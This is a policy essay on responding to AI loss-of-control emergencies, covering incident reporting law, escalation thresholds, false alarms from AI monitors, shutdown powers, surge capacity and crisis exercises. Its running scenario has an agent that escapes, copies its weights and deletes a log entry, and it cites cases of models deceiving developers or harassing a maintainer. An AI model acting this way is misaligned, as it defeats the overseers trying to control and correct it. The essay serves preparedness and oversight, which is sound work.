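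The voluntary EU code explains how companies can meet Article 55, which is binding. The Chinese guide comes from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, and is technical advice rather than law. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260 has adopted China's four-phase emergency framework for AI. The four severity levels follow the pattern Chinese officials already use for floods and industrial accidents, so a local official who receives a report at least has a familiar scale.

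Published accounts disagree about whether Article 73 applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some of them, to 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Chapter III, which decides which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, where the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies. The article therefore formally applies, but in practice it requires almost nothing before December 2027, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems and the rules that put a system in that class do not take effect until then. For a general-purpose model that escapes from its developer, the relevant duty is in Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

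These rules would treat the overnight escape differently. Under the EU code, a signatory would have five days to report it if the model had copied out its own weights. SB 53 covers stolen weights and loss of control only if someone has been harmed. Its only category that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The deleted log entry might qualify. If the agent had left the log alone, the company might not have to report the escape to California.

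Gomez and colleagues consider it a basic fault in both SB 53 and the AI Act that they rely on harm to trigger reporting. A developer can see that a model's weights have been stolen, but not what someone does with them on another computer. If the developer has to wait for news of a death before reporting the theft, the best time to act may have passed.

A short reporting deadline does little good if nobody notices the incident, because deadlines generally run from discovery. In July 2026, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Its developer found out in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the police complained of a delay of about two months. Almost all of that time passed before the developer discovered the tip, so a 72-hour reporting rule would have saved at most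 a few days, while better monitoring might have saved two months.

A White House task force has demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, and then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Experience with cyberattacks suggests that setting up this process could be slow. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, found that the rule needed to put the law into effect was still awaiting White House review in November 2026. By contrast, civilian federal agencies must report an incident within one hour under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023), while reporting by everyone else is voluntary.

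Companies have another reason to delay reporting. As Hoefer points out, a candid report records which safeguard failed and what the engineers knew at the time. This information helps other developers prevent future incidents, but it could also help someone sue or prosecute the company. A government that wants early reports could keep them confidential, as California partly does by exempting them from its public-records law, or could bar anyone from using them as evidence. Either measure would encourage candour but put people harmed by the incident at some disadvantage.

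### When a company's problem becomes a national one

An official who receives a prompt report must still decide whether to escalate the incident. An escalation threshold is the agreed point at which an incident passes to a higher authority or triggers an emergency response. In 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND found that developers' safety frameworks handled escalation inconsistently, and that "no clear thresholds" existed for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended a shared definition of loss of control, well-defined escalation protocols, regular exercises, and channels through which employees could safely raise concerns. The October 2026 guidance set no escalation thresholds and left even severity scores for later.

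American cyber officials have a scale they could adapt for AI incidents. Staff score an incident in several categories, then add the weighted scores to get a number from 0 to 100, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. That number determines the incident's level, from "baseline" to "emergency". Officials also consider whether the incident belongs to a larger campaign. They have a national plan for responding to major cyber incidents as well. In a draft update, CISA (2025) stressed that the plan was a flexible structure and could not be a step-by-step manual.

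A weighted average would be a risky way to judge the severity of an escaped model. Suppose officials weighted five categories equally, and the model scored 100 for potential harm but only 10 in each of the other four because it had not damaged anything yet. Its average would be 28, which might put it near the bottom of the severity scale.

Gomez and colleagues avoid this by letting some events skip the scoring. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, which assessors work through in order. The result is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is necessary. The table applies the criteria to the overnight escape and to a version in which the gateway worked.

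| Criterion | If the weights got out | If the gateway blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause the incident? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example as a military matter? | No | No |
| 3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did weights leave, or did the developer lose control? | Yes: escalate at once | No |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | | Not that anyone knows |
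| 5. Has it caused harm of a recognised type, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | | No |
| 6. Does containment need other countries? | | No |
| 7. Has it done permanent harm with effects across borders? | | No |
| 8. Did a close call reveal a fault that could affect others? | | Yes, if other developers use the same gateway: alert |

The third criterion follows a precedent in public health. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think an event justifies the same treatment if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. In their summary of the work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado add that a trigger is useful only if someone has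 the data to tell when it has occurred.

Applied to ten incidents, most of them real, the criteria produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards. A Chinese-linked group's use of an AI coding tool for espionage was escalated immediately. An AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work produced only an alert. An alleged plot to make ricin, a poison, was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That result may be correct, but it exposes a weakness in the order of the criteria. In the first hours of a biological attack, investigators may not know whether the attacker used a model, and the first criterion could rule out the case before anyone considered its severity.

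Harm that accumulates across many cases is difficult to assess for another reason. At its peak, the Grok chatbot generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each might rate a 2 or 3 for severity, so an official assessing them one by one would never escalate. The fourth criterion lets assessors group such cases, as banks in the EU must do when several computer failures have the same cause. But even as a group, the images did not reach level 4 in any single category when the researchers applied the scale's numerical definitions. The researchers therefore escalated on a judgement about the combined harm, and another team might have decided differently.

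Some harms are ongoing and have no distinct start to report. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 of ChatGPT's users each week showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A threshold based on the number of people affected would be exceeded every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal level of such a harm and escalating only when its rate, severity or spread changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

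The level of a reporting threshold matters as much as its form. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are high compared with those in EU financial rules, which use several smaller measures for computer failures, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses. An official using the European figures would hear about far more incidents and learn what an ordinary month looks like, but would also have far more reports to read, nearly all about events that never became emergencies.

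### The false-alarm problem

This problem is worse for the engineer on call, because monitors produce alerts much faster than companies produce reports. Suppose one alert in 10,000 is a true emergency, and a further test, perhaps a second AI system that reads the agent's full record, correctly flags 95% of the true emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of a million alerts, the test would flag 95 of the 100 true emergencies and 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged alerts would be true emergencies.

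| | True emergencies | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the test | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Of the 10,094 flagged alerts, 95 are real, so the chance that a flagged alert is a true emergency is 0.94%. Most alerts are false alarms because harmless events are so common that 1% of them far outnumber 95% of the emergencies.

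At a company with 100 alerts a day, engineers would see about one flagged alert a day and a real emergency about every three and a half months, or 105 false alarms for each real one. People in that position tend to stop taking alarms seriously, and a real emergency looks much like the false alarms before it.

More tests help if they make different mistakes. If a second test is equally accurate and independent of the first, 90 true emergencies and 100 false alarms pass both, and the chance that an alert is real rises to 47%. A third such test raises it to 99%. Each test also misses 5% of the real emergencies that reach it, so the three together miss about 14 of the original 100. Independence is hard to achieve, though. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, it will repeat the first one's mistakes, and the chance will stay at 0.94%. This supports the agencies' advice not to rely on AI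 monitors alone.

Whether a 0.94% chance that the alert is real is high enough to act on depends on the proposed action. By the break-even test, an action is worth taking when that chance exceeds the cost of acting divided by the damage averted. Suppose prompt action in a real emergency would avert $1 billion in damage.

| Action | Cost | Worth taking if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Wake another engineer | $1,000 | 0.0001% |
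| Pause the test | $100,000 | 0.01% |
| Call national officials | $1 million | 0.1% |
| Shut down several data centres | $500 million | 50% |

With invented but fairly reasonable costs, one flag justifies a pause and a call to Washington, though the call will be a false alarm 99 times in 100. Even two flags don't quite justify a shutdown. So it makes sense to set several thresholds, with minor, reversible steps at low probabilities and drastic ones only after more checks. OpenAI's practice of pausing unless staff can quickly rule out a breach fits among the minor steps.

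Waiting for more checks can allow more damage. If the second test takes six hours and half of the avoidable damage happens in that time, the damage averted falls to $500 million and the break-even chance for every later action doubles. A shutdown would then not be worth its cost even if everyone were certain that the incident was real. Officials may therefore have to choose between acting on poor evidence and acting too late to help.

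All these figures assume that one alert in 10,000 is real. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance that a flagged alert is real rises to 8.7%. If it is one in a million, the chance is below 0.01%, and even pausing the test is no longer worthwhile. Supporters of preparedness can plan for an emergency without estimating how likely it is, but the people who run the resulting system need such an estimate to sort its alerts. Anyone who sets the monitor to flag more or fewer events is acting on a view of how common real emergencies are.

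Some of these probabilities are much easier to estimate than the chance of an AI catastrophe this century. A company that receives thousands of alerts a year can count how many turned out to be control incidents, and can stage escapes to see how many its monitors catch. In Knight's terms, alerts are more like the houses an insurer covers than the manufacturer's unique decision. Near-miss reports from several developers would add to the record if the developers used the same definitions. The official who has to make a judgement at 8:00 has no such record. Nobody has seen a control incident grow into a national catastrophe, so the official has to estimate the chance that this one will with little more evidence than the forecasters had.

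## Authority, containment, extra staff and recovery

Suppose the official who took the 8:00 call decides that the overnight escape is a national emergency. She wants the developer's full logs, a search of several cloud companies' machines for copies of the model, and a halt to public use of another model that may have the same fault. The companies may agree, but if one refuses or asks for a week to consult its lawyers, she needs the legal power to compel it. She also needs people who can carry out her orders, and a way to keep hospitals and banks running if those orders disconnect them.

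### Who may give the order

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, reported that British ministers lacked the legal powers they would need in an AI emergency. Gevao writes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that CLTR wanted a planned AI bill to let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the CLTR report, told TIME that ministers might pull levers in an emergency and find them "not really attached to anything". He doubted that laws from 20 or 50 years ago would work. Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act, dates from 2004, and Mason notes in *When war comes home* that no government has ever used its powers.

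Shaffer Shane proposed emergency powers as a substitute for regulating AI models. He assumed that companies would release models that were more dangerous, and more widely available, than he would like, and asked how a country could prepare for that.

Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed one of the missing powers in June 2026. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would have let a minister shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency. Ten MPs from three parties and one independent supported it. According to the full text in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network was already compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had contributed, and that the result was a catastrophic risk.

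The overnight escape would probably not have qualified, because Sobel's clause counted only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and the escaped agent had not been released. The clause would also have required data-centre operators to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister, hold regular exercises and complete a review before restarting. Those duties matter as much as the power to order a shutdown, because an order achieves little if the operator cannot tell whether it is genuine.

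In July, Sobel urged the House of Lords to take up the clause, though he accepted that a kill switch had limits (*Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, The House). Members of the Lords called for such powers in early September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government refused within days. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The government's reason was that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere (BBC, relayed by Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

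That is a good reply for a model that runs on American servers or whose weights anyone can download, but it is weaker for an agent attacking the British grid from a data centre in London. Greater London is Europe's largest data-centre market, so a domestic switch would cover some incidents, though a government could not count on it covering the next one.

Ministers have been more willing to seek information. On 12 October the government announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and a week later it tabled its own amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help officials find out how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Regulations and a consultation with industry would settle the details later. If the amendment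 passes, ministers will have part of what CLTR asked for, but still no power to shut down a model.

The United States has plans for responding to AI incidents but few settled powers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to bring AI into the standards and equipment of incident-response teams, to revise the playbooks that the cybersecurity agency CISA writes for federal agencies, and to set up a centre where companies and government share warnings about AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the plan a "high-level blueprint" with open questions about authorities. It recommended making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, the lead agency for AI risks. The October 2026 guidance on control incidents carries out some of the plan's standards work, but companies are free to ignore it, and none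 of the plan's items lets an official order a company to stop a model.

American officials can nevertheless act against a released model. In the June debate on the British bill, an MP cited the US government's recent decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The example shows that a government can restrict a model quickly, but also that, for Britain, that government may be a foreign one.

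Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. This is the clearest power over a model in any of the three Western jurisdictions. But its purpose is to enforce the Act against companies selling in Europe, and the Commission may have to evaluate the model first. A recall also does not affect copies that have already left the provider's computers.

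On paper, China has the most complete emergency system of the four. Since the early 2000s its officials have worked under the "One Plan, Three Systems" framework, which assigns responsibilities, lets them mobilise resources quickly and requires them to prepare. The national plan of February 2025 and TC260's four-phase guidelines extended that system to AI. Zhang and colleagues also describe 2023 rules that require public-facing AI services able to influence public opinion to register and pass a security assessment. Regulators therefore know whom to contact, and companies that want to stay on the market have reason to cooperate.

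Zhang and colleagues add that these rules mostly address forbidden content and ordinary security failures. Officials who are used to getting text removed may have no experience containing an escaped agent. The registration rules apply to services offered to the public, so an unreleased model could escape from a Chinese laboratory without ever being registered.

### Imminent danger as a legal test

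In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the draft, the government could block an AI model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

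How much this would restrict the government depends on how likely a judge requires a catastrophe to be. Suppose that suspending a popular model for a week would cost $1 billion and avert $100 billion of damage if the danger were real. The suspension passes the break-even test if the chance of real danger is above 1%. If a judge wanted the danger to be more likely than not, the government would lose every case in which that chance was between 1% and 50%. In the false-alarm example, even an alert that passed two independent tests had a 47% chance of being real, so it would not meet the judge's standard.

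The requirement that a danger be imminent is a second obstacle. Thieves who copy a model's weights may need months to turn them into a weapon, so the danger might not count as imminent during the few hours when a search could still find the copy.

A court hearing protects companies from officials who exaggerate. If the true chance of danger were 0.1% and a nervous official put it at 10%, an unchecked suspension would waste $900 million on average. A law could give some protection against both mistakes by requiring stronger evidence for longer orders. For example, an official could impose a 48-hour pause on reasonable suspicion but would need a judge's approval to extend it.

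*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require a developer to write a "national security case" before releasing a model, setting out why the model is safe. Anything that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, however likely or unlikely a catastrophe was. For example, if the developer had claimed that its agents could not reach the open internet, one unexplained connection would be an incident. The developer would have to tell a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency containment if appropriate and investigate afterwards. This works only for dangers that the developer thought to make a claim about, and the proposal as it stands would not cover a model still in testing.

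### Powers that spread and persist

Governments often use emergency powers beyond their original purpose. At the start of the Second World War, Parliament let British ministers rule by decree with almost no judicial oversight. Mason counts 377 such decrees, which limited free speech, movement, the right to strike and trial by jury. Crisis arrangements can also become permanent. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, notes that critics of the response to the 2008 financial crisis thought it entrenched the dominance of technocrats and financial regulators. Two bodies that gained importance in that crisis, the G20 and the Financial Stability Board, still coordinate global finance almost 20 years later. Many people would count that as a success, so a power that outlasts its crisis is not necessarily a mistake.

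AI makes the objection more serious because a seizure of power is one of the catastrophes that governments are preparing for. A leader who can switch off data centres in an emergency could declare an emergency and switch off the systems that opponents, newspapers or courts rely on. Even milder powers worry some people. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) objected that the October amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

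An enemy could also attack a shutdown mechanism. In the June debate, the chair of Parliament's national security committee recalled that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which could have disabled whole transport networks. A secure line that lets a minister stop every large data centre in Britain would be a valuable target for the same reason.

Sobel's clause had some safeguards. Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have had to explain it to Parliament and try to arrange a debate. If officials took over a site because its operator had not met its duties, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation. But the clause set no date on which a shutdown order would lapse. The simplest protection against an order that persists is to have it lapse unless ministers persuade Parliament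 to renew it every few weeks.

Chatham House recommends narrow powers, such as demanding data quickly or temporarily limiting a company's operations, that take effect automatically when a predefined trigger occurs. Courts and public reporting would keep these powers in check. An automatic trigger stops a minister from inventing an emergency, but it requires agreed escalation thresholds, which the October 2026 guidance left out. A badly chosen trigger could also impose unwanted restrictions.

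### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

Whoever has authority to act must decide what to switch off. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. No response plan helps when regaining control is impossible, so he would spend money beforehand to make such incidents rarer. For instance, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could keep a physical off switch that nobody can override through a network.

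For the cases that are merely very costly, he distinguishes accidental losses of control from those involving an adversary. In an accident, no AI system is trying to defeat its operators. For example, many systems might interact too fast for people to supervise and drain a market of cash, as in a stock-market flash crash. The remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic interruption that people set up in advance and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range.

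In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher would respond with escalation, a ladder of increasingly drastic steps that he borrows from nuclear strategy. Each further step needs authorisation from higher-ranking officials, who keep it in force until they have checked that the threat is gone.

He also sorts incidents into three classes, according to how much disruption they justify.

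| Class | Disruption justified | Circuit breakers for an accident | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the rogue one |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power, with other countries' help |
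| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic harm to avoid an existential one |

He thinks governments could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political opposition, because they resemble devices that people already accept. He would generally keep them out of Class 2, where one false alarm could itself be a disaster.

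In the first hours, officials may not know whether they face an accident or an adversary, because some accidents involving many AI systems look deliberate. If they mistake an adversary for an accident, they may reset the circuit breaker after a brief check and let the system resume, while the opposite mistake may keep services off needlessly for weeks. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling the two apart matters a great deal but leaves the problem to later work. He also counts gradual loss of control as an accident, in which people come to depend on AI over years and forget how to manage without it. A circuit breaker does not suit that case because there is no sudden change to trip it.

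Most existing arrangements are for Class 0 incidents. The American guidance tells developers to build ways to stop their own agents, and the Chinese guidelines tell providers to act quickly on emergencies in their services. A Class 1 shutdown would involve many companies at once. Gruetzemacher's list for the national level includes legal authority to stop AI systems across whole sectors, networks that engineers have set up in advance so they can be divided, and control over who gets computing power in an emergency. A country that acted alone could still fail, since copies of the model might be running abroad.

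### What a shutdown costs

Gruetzemacher thinks losing digital networks for days could break supply chains, and that a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He therefore suggests setting the threshold for each class at roughly the damage its measures would cause. Officials would cut off a network once the incident had done about as much harm as the cutoff would.

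This rule has the same weakness as reporting laws that apply only after someone is hurt. An escaped model that has copied itself to a thousand machines and done nothing else has caused almost no damage, but that may be the best time to stop it. The break-even test avoids this problem because it includes future damage.

The cost also depends on how long the shutdown lasts. Cutting off the infrastructure an AI system needs may stop it without destroying it. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring service too early would bring back the original emergency, so responders have to find and remove the system first. Suppose a network shutdown costs $10 billion a day and would avert $2 trillion of damage in a real emergency.

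| Length of shutdown | Cost | Worth ordering if the chance of a real emergency is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $30 billion | 1.5% |
| 30 days | $300 billion | 15% |
| 30 days, with backup services that halve the daily cost | $150 billion | 7.5% |

A government that can search quickly, or keep essential services going by other means, can therefore justify a shutdown on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are also more likely to have the courage to act when they know the country can bear the consequences. He adds that a believable threat of shutdown might deter an AI system that was considering a takeover. This second claim is much more speculative, because it assumes the system would plan ahead and weigh risks roughly as a hostile state would.

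### Surge capacity for AI

Surge capacity means the staff, equipment and authority that a government can add quickly when demand exceeds normal levels. An AI emergency would need rather different reserves from the beds and nurses that health planners usually think of.

| In a pandemic | In an AI emergency | How the reserve could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retired doctors and nurses who agree to return | Engineers on call who can trace an agent and stop it | Those with the right skills already work for the company in trouble |
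| Contracts with private laboratories | Agreements for cloud companies to search for a model and isolate it | A company wants a court order before it will look |
| Spare beds and ventilators | Computing power set aside for defenders | The shutdown disconnects it |
| Treating patients at home | Running payments, deliveries and hospital records by hand | Nobody remembers how |

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which leads Britain's response to cyberattacks, classed 204 incidents as nationally significant in its 2025 review, according to POST, Parliament's science office. That is about four a week. Suppose each one occupies five responders for three weeks. About 12 incidents would be open at any time, and they would need 60 people. If AI-assisted attacks tripled the number of incidents, the country would need 180 people. The original 60 would already be fully occupied, however skilled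 they were, so it would have to find another 120 within days.

The 2017 WannaCry attack shows how much damage malicious software can do when trained help is scarce. Within a day, WannaCry had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It locked files at over a third of the trusts that run England's National Health Service, and some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. The attack cost the health service £92 million. An independent security researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying an internet domain name. According to Chatham House, informal contacts between companies and officials may have made the response faster. A government could build on such contacts by keeping a list of outside experts, with contracts and security clearances already in place.

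Most of the money so far has gone to permanent organisations. Britain pays for the NCSC and its AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though CNAS was still urging Washington in November 2025 to fund it sufficiently. China has a national computer emergency team, which helped write the country's AI safety framework. The EU comes closest to a true reserve. Its Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025 created a pool of private security firms that member states can call in after a large cyberattack, and the EU's cybersecurity agency received €36 million to run the pool for three years. Those firms could help repair a power company that an AI agent had hacked, but none of the four governments appears to have funded a reserve for finding copies of the agent itself.

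Chatham House proposes that allied countries share rapid-response teams, which the international network of AI safety institutes could host. Pooling is efficient if emergencies affect one country at a time. If five countries each keep 40 responders, any one of them can call on 200. But if an escaped model spread through all five countries at once, each would have only its own 40, so a country that relied on the pool would be short of responders in the worst case.

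Britain would face a similar problem with computing power. In the June debate, an MP complained that the public sector relied heavily on two American cloud companies, Amazon and Microsoft, while the government's own hosting service held only 4% of its older systems. British responders who depended on those companies could lose their tools in the shutdown they had ordered. They could also lose access to American AI models, as foreign users of Fable 5 did. Kelly's report on the proposed kill switch said that British firms, too, should rely less on foreign technology.

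### A registry of response plans

Reserves are of little use if the organisations holding them have incompatible plans. Mengesha proposes a registry to find such conflicts early. Companies and agencies would file if-then plans with a public authority, each responding to a scenario from the authority's published library.

In a scenario like the overnight escape, the developer might file a plan that relies on cloud companies to search for copies within six hours, while a cloud company files a plan to search customers' machines only under a court order. Each plan looks sensible alone, but comparing them reveals that the search would not start on time. Lawyers could then resolve the conflict before an emergency.

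Filing an honest plan costs money and exposes a company's weaknesses, so Mengesha suggests rewards as well as penalties. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to publicly owned computing power or priority for government contracts. A technical panel whose members change over time would choose the scenarios and the marking scheme, which should make it harder for the industry to capture the process. The scenarios could be public, but only the authority and the organisations involved would see the plans.

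Mengesha thinks openness about plans could improve coordination a good deal even if the plans weren't legally binding. That seems right for misunderstandings like the one over the search, where both sides want to cooperate. Openness would help less with a company that knows it will lose customers in a shutdown and has deliberately written a vague plan. Organisations would also have to keep paying for the registry in quiet years. Mengesha expects that without steady investment in live warning signs, monitoring would decay into periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

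The registry is still a proposal, but governments have comparable arrangements in other fields. In the United States, each critical sector, such as energy, has a designated agency that brings its owners and operators together through permanent channels. CNAS recommends naming a lead agency for AI risks, which would be a first step towards a similar arrangement and much cheaper than a full registry.

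### Agreements ready to sign

An AI emergency may involve companies in several countries, whose governments would have to agree on what to do. Chatham House suggests drafting international agreements in advance and leaving them unsigned until a crisis creates the political will. Its example is the Kigali Amendment, a plan to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft was ready years before countries adopted the amendment in 2016.

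A useful draft would settle the main obligations, the wording and the means of enforcement before a crisis. It would come in parts, so that governments could adopt only those that suited the crisis, and existing bodies would enforce it. Diplomats can discuss such a draft more freely than a treaty they are about to sign, because nobody has to give anything up yet.

Governments had years to reach agreement in the Kigali case but might have only an afternoon in an AI emergency, and Chatham House thinks that negotiations among many countries would be too slow. Pre-drafted treaties are therefore more likely to shape the rules that follow a crisis than to help contain it. For the emergency itself, Chatham House recommends direct lines between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It also wants international bodies to write protocols they can use without a new treaty.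 The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

Past crises suggest that such preparation helps mainly where institutions already exist. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries had legal powers, shared data and a common understanding of how a banking panic spreads. During COVID-19, the World Health Organization could declare an emergency but could not enforce a response, and countries competed for vaccines. Chatham House also thinks cooperation is easier when a crisis hurts all the major powers about equally. An escaped model that damaged one country's banks but not its rivals' would not meet that condition.

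### Restoring services

Engineers reconnect customers as fast as they safely can after an ordinary power cut, but after a loss of control, each reconnection could also let the AI system start running again. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" for checks, and under the American guidance, developers should verify containment before they resume work. Gruetzemacher would also consider a recovery poor if the government kept its emergency powers for good, however quickly it restored electricity.

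General emergency planning helps most with recovery, because people need food and medicine no matter why the network was disconnected. That planning still has gaps. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for keeping society running after a disaster, but Gruetzemacher says the public cannot tell whether its plans would still work if critical infrastructure failed nationwide. China's guidelines include a recovery phase in which providers review their own response, a much narrower task than feeding a city. The EU's main cybersecurity directive covers food distribution, but the British bill did not. The chair of the national security committee proposed adding it, arguing that a breakdown in food supplies would threaten lives and that empty shelves could lead to rioting.

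In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Jackson (2026) gives governments a more self-interested reason to spend money on preparedness. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of economic life, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complicated and closely connected. In a survey he cites, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. The cost of these accidents would reduce what a country gains from AI.

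Suppose one country starts earning $1 trillion a year from advanced AI but loses 40% of it to accidents. A second country starts two years later with the same income and loses only 10%. The first keeps $600 billion a year and the second $900 billion, so the second catches up six years after the first started, when each has kept $3.6 trillion. Jackson concludes that resilience, which people usually discuss as a matter of safety, can be a competitive advantage.

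His argument is about frequent accidents well short of a catastrophe, so even a finance minister who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely could accept it as a reason to pay for backup systems and trained responders. But it would not justify everything a Class 1 shutdown might require. Few ordinary accidents would require distributing a country's food for a month without computer networks, so a government that wants to be able to do this has to decide how seriously to take the rarer danger.

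## What exercises for AI crises have tested

Officials can learn some of what they would lack in an AI emergency by rehearsing one. Agencies, think tanks and AI companies have tried this, nearly always by putting people in a room and asking what they would do.

### How organisers build an exercise

Organisers start with objectives, the particular things they want to learn. For the overnight escape, one objective might be to learn whether the developer's security team can reach an official with the authority to act. The organisers then write a scenario that makes participants attempt this, and a timetable for giving them new information. For example, at 5:00 on the exercise clock, participants learn that the agent sent several large files to an outside server. At 6:00, a journalist rings to ask about it.

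Observers who take no part in the decisions record what people choose, how long they take and what they ask for but cannot get. An after-action report compares these notes with the exercise's objectives. The organisers should then write a correction plan that gives every problem an owner and a deadline. An entry such as "the head of security will test a 24-hour number for the federal duty officer by 1 March" is more useful than "improve communication with government" because a manager can check whether it was done.

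How much an exercise reveals depends on how much of the real work people do.

| Type | What people would do in the overnight escape | What organisers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Executives and officials discuss whom they would call and what they would order | Whether they agree on who is in charge |
| Functional | Staff at their own desks receive a staged alert, ring the real duty officer and draft the request to a cloud company | How long each step takes, and whether the phone numbers work |
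| Full-scale | Cloud companies search real machines for a harmless marked file and disconnect some of them, while a hospital switches to paper records | Whether the search finds the file and the hospital copes |

The AI exercises that organisers have described publicly appear to be discussions. CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024 and another that September. It drew on both to write a playbook on sharing information about such incidents, published in January 2025.

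Other governments and legislators have since tried the format. *AI National Security Scenarios* resulted from a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives considered how to respond to Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a simulated crisis over Taiwan. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reported that some of the simulated attackers used AI.

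### Two hours in the Situation Room

The largest published series appears to be RAND's Day After AGI exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any mental task a person can. Rich Girven of RAND described the goal of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". He wrote in late 2025 that his team had run 52 exercises in a year, using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, that is about 13 people per exercise. The total number of exercises is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

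Participants need no preparation. In the American version, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on events 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. They discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared and recommend a course of action to the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first decisions.

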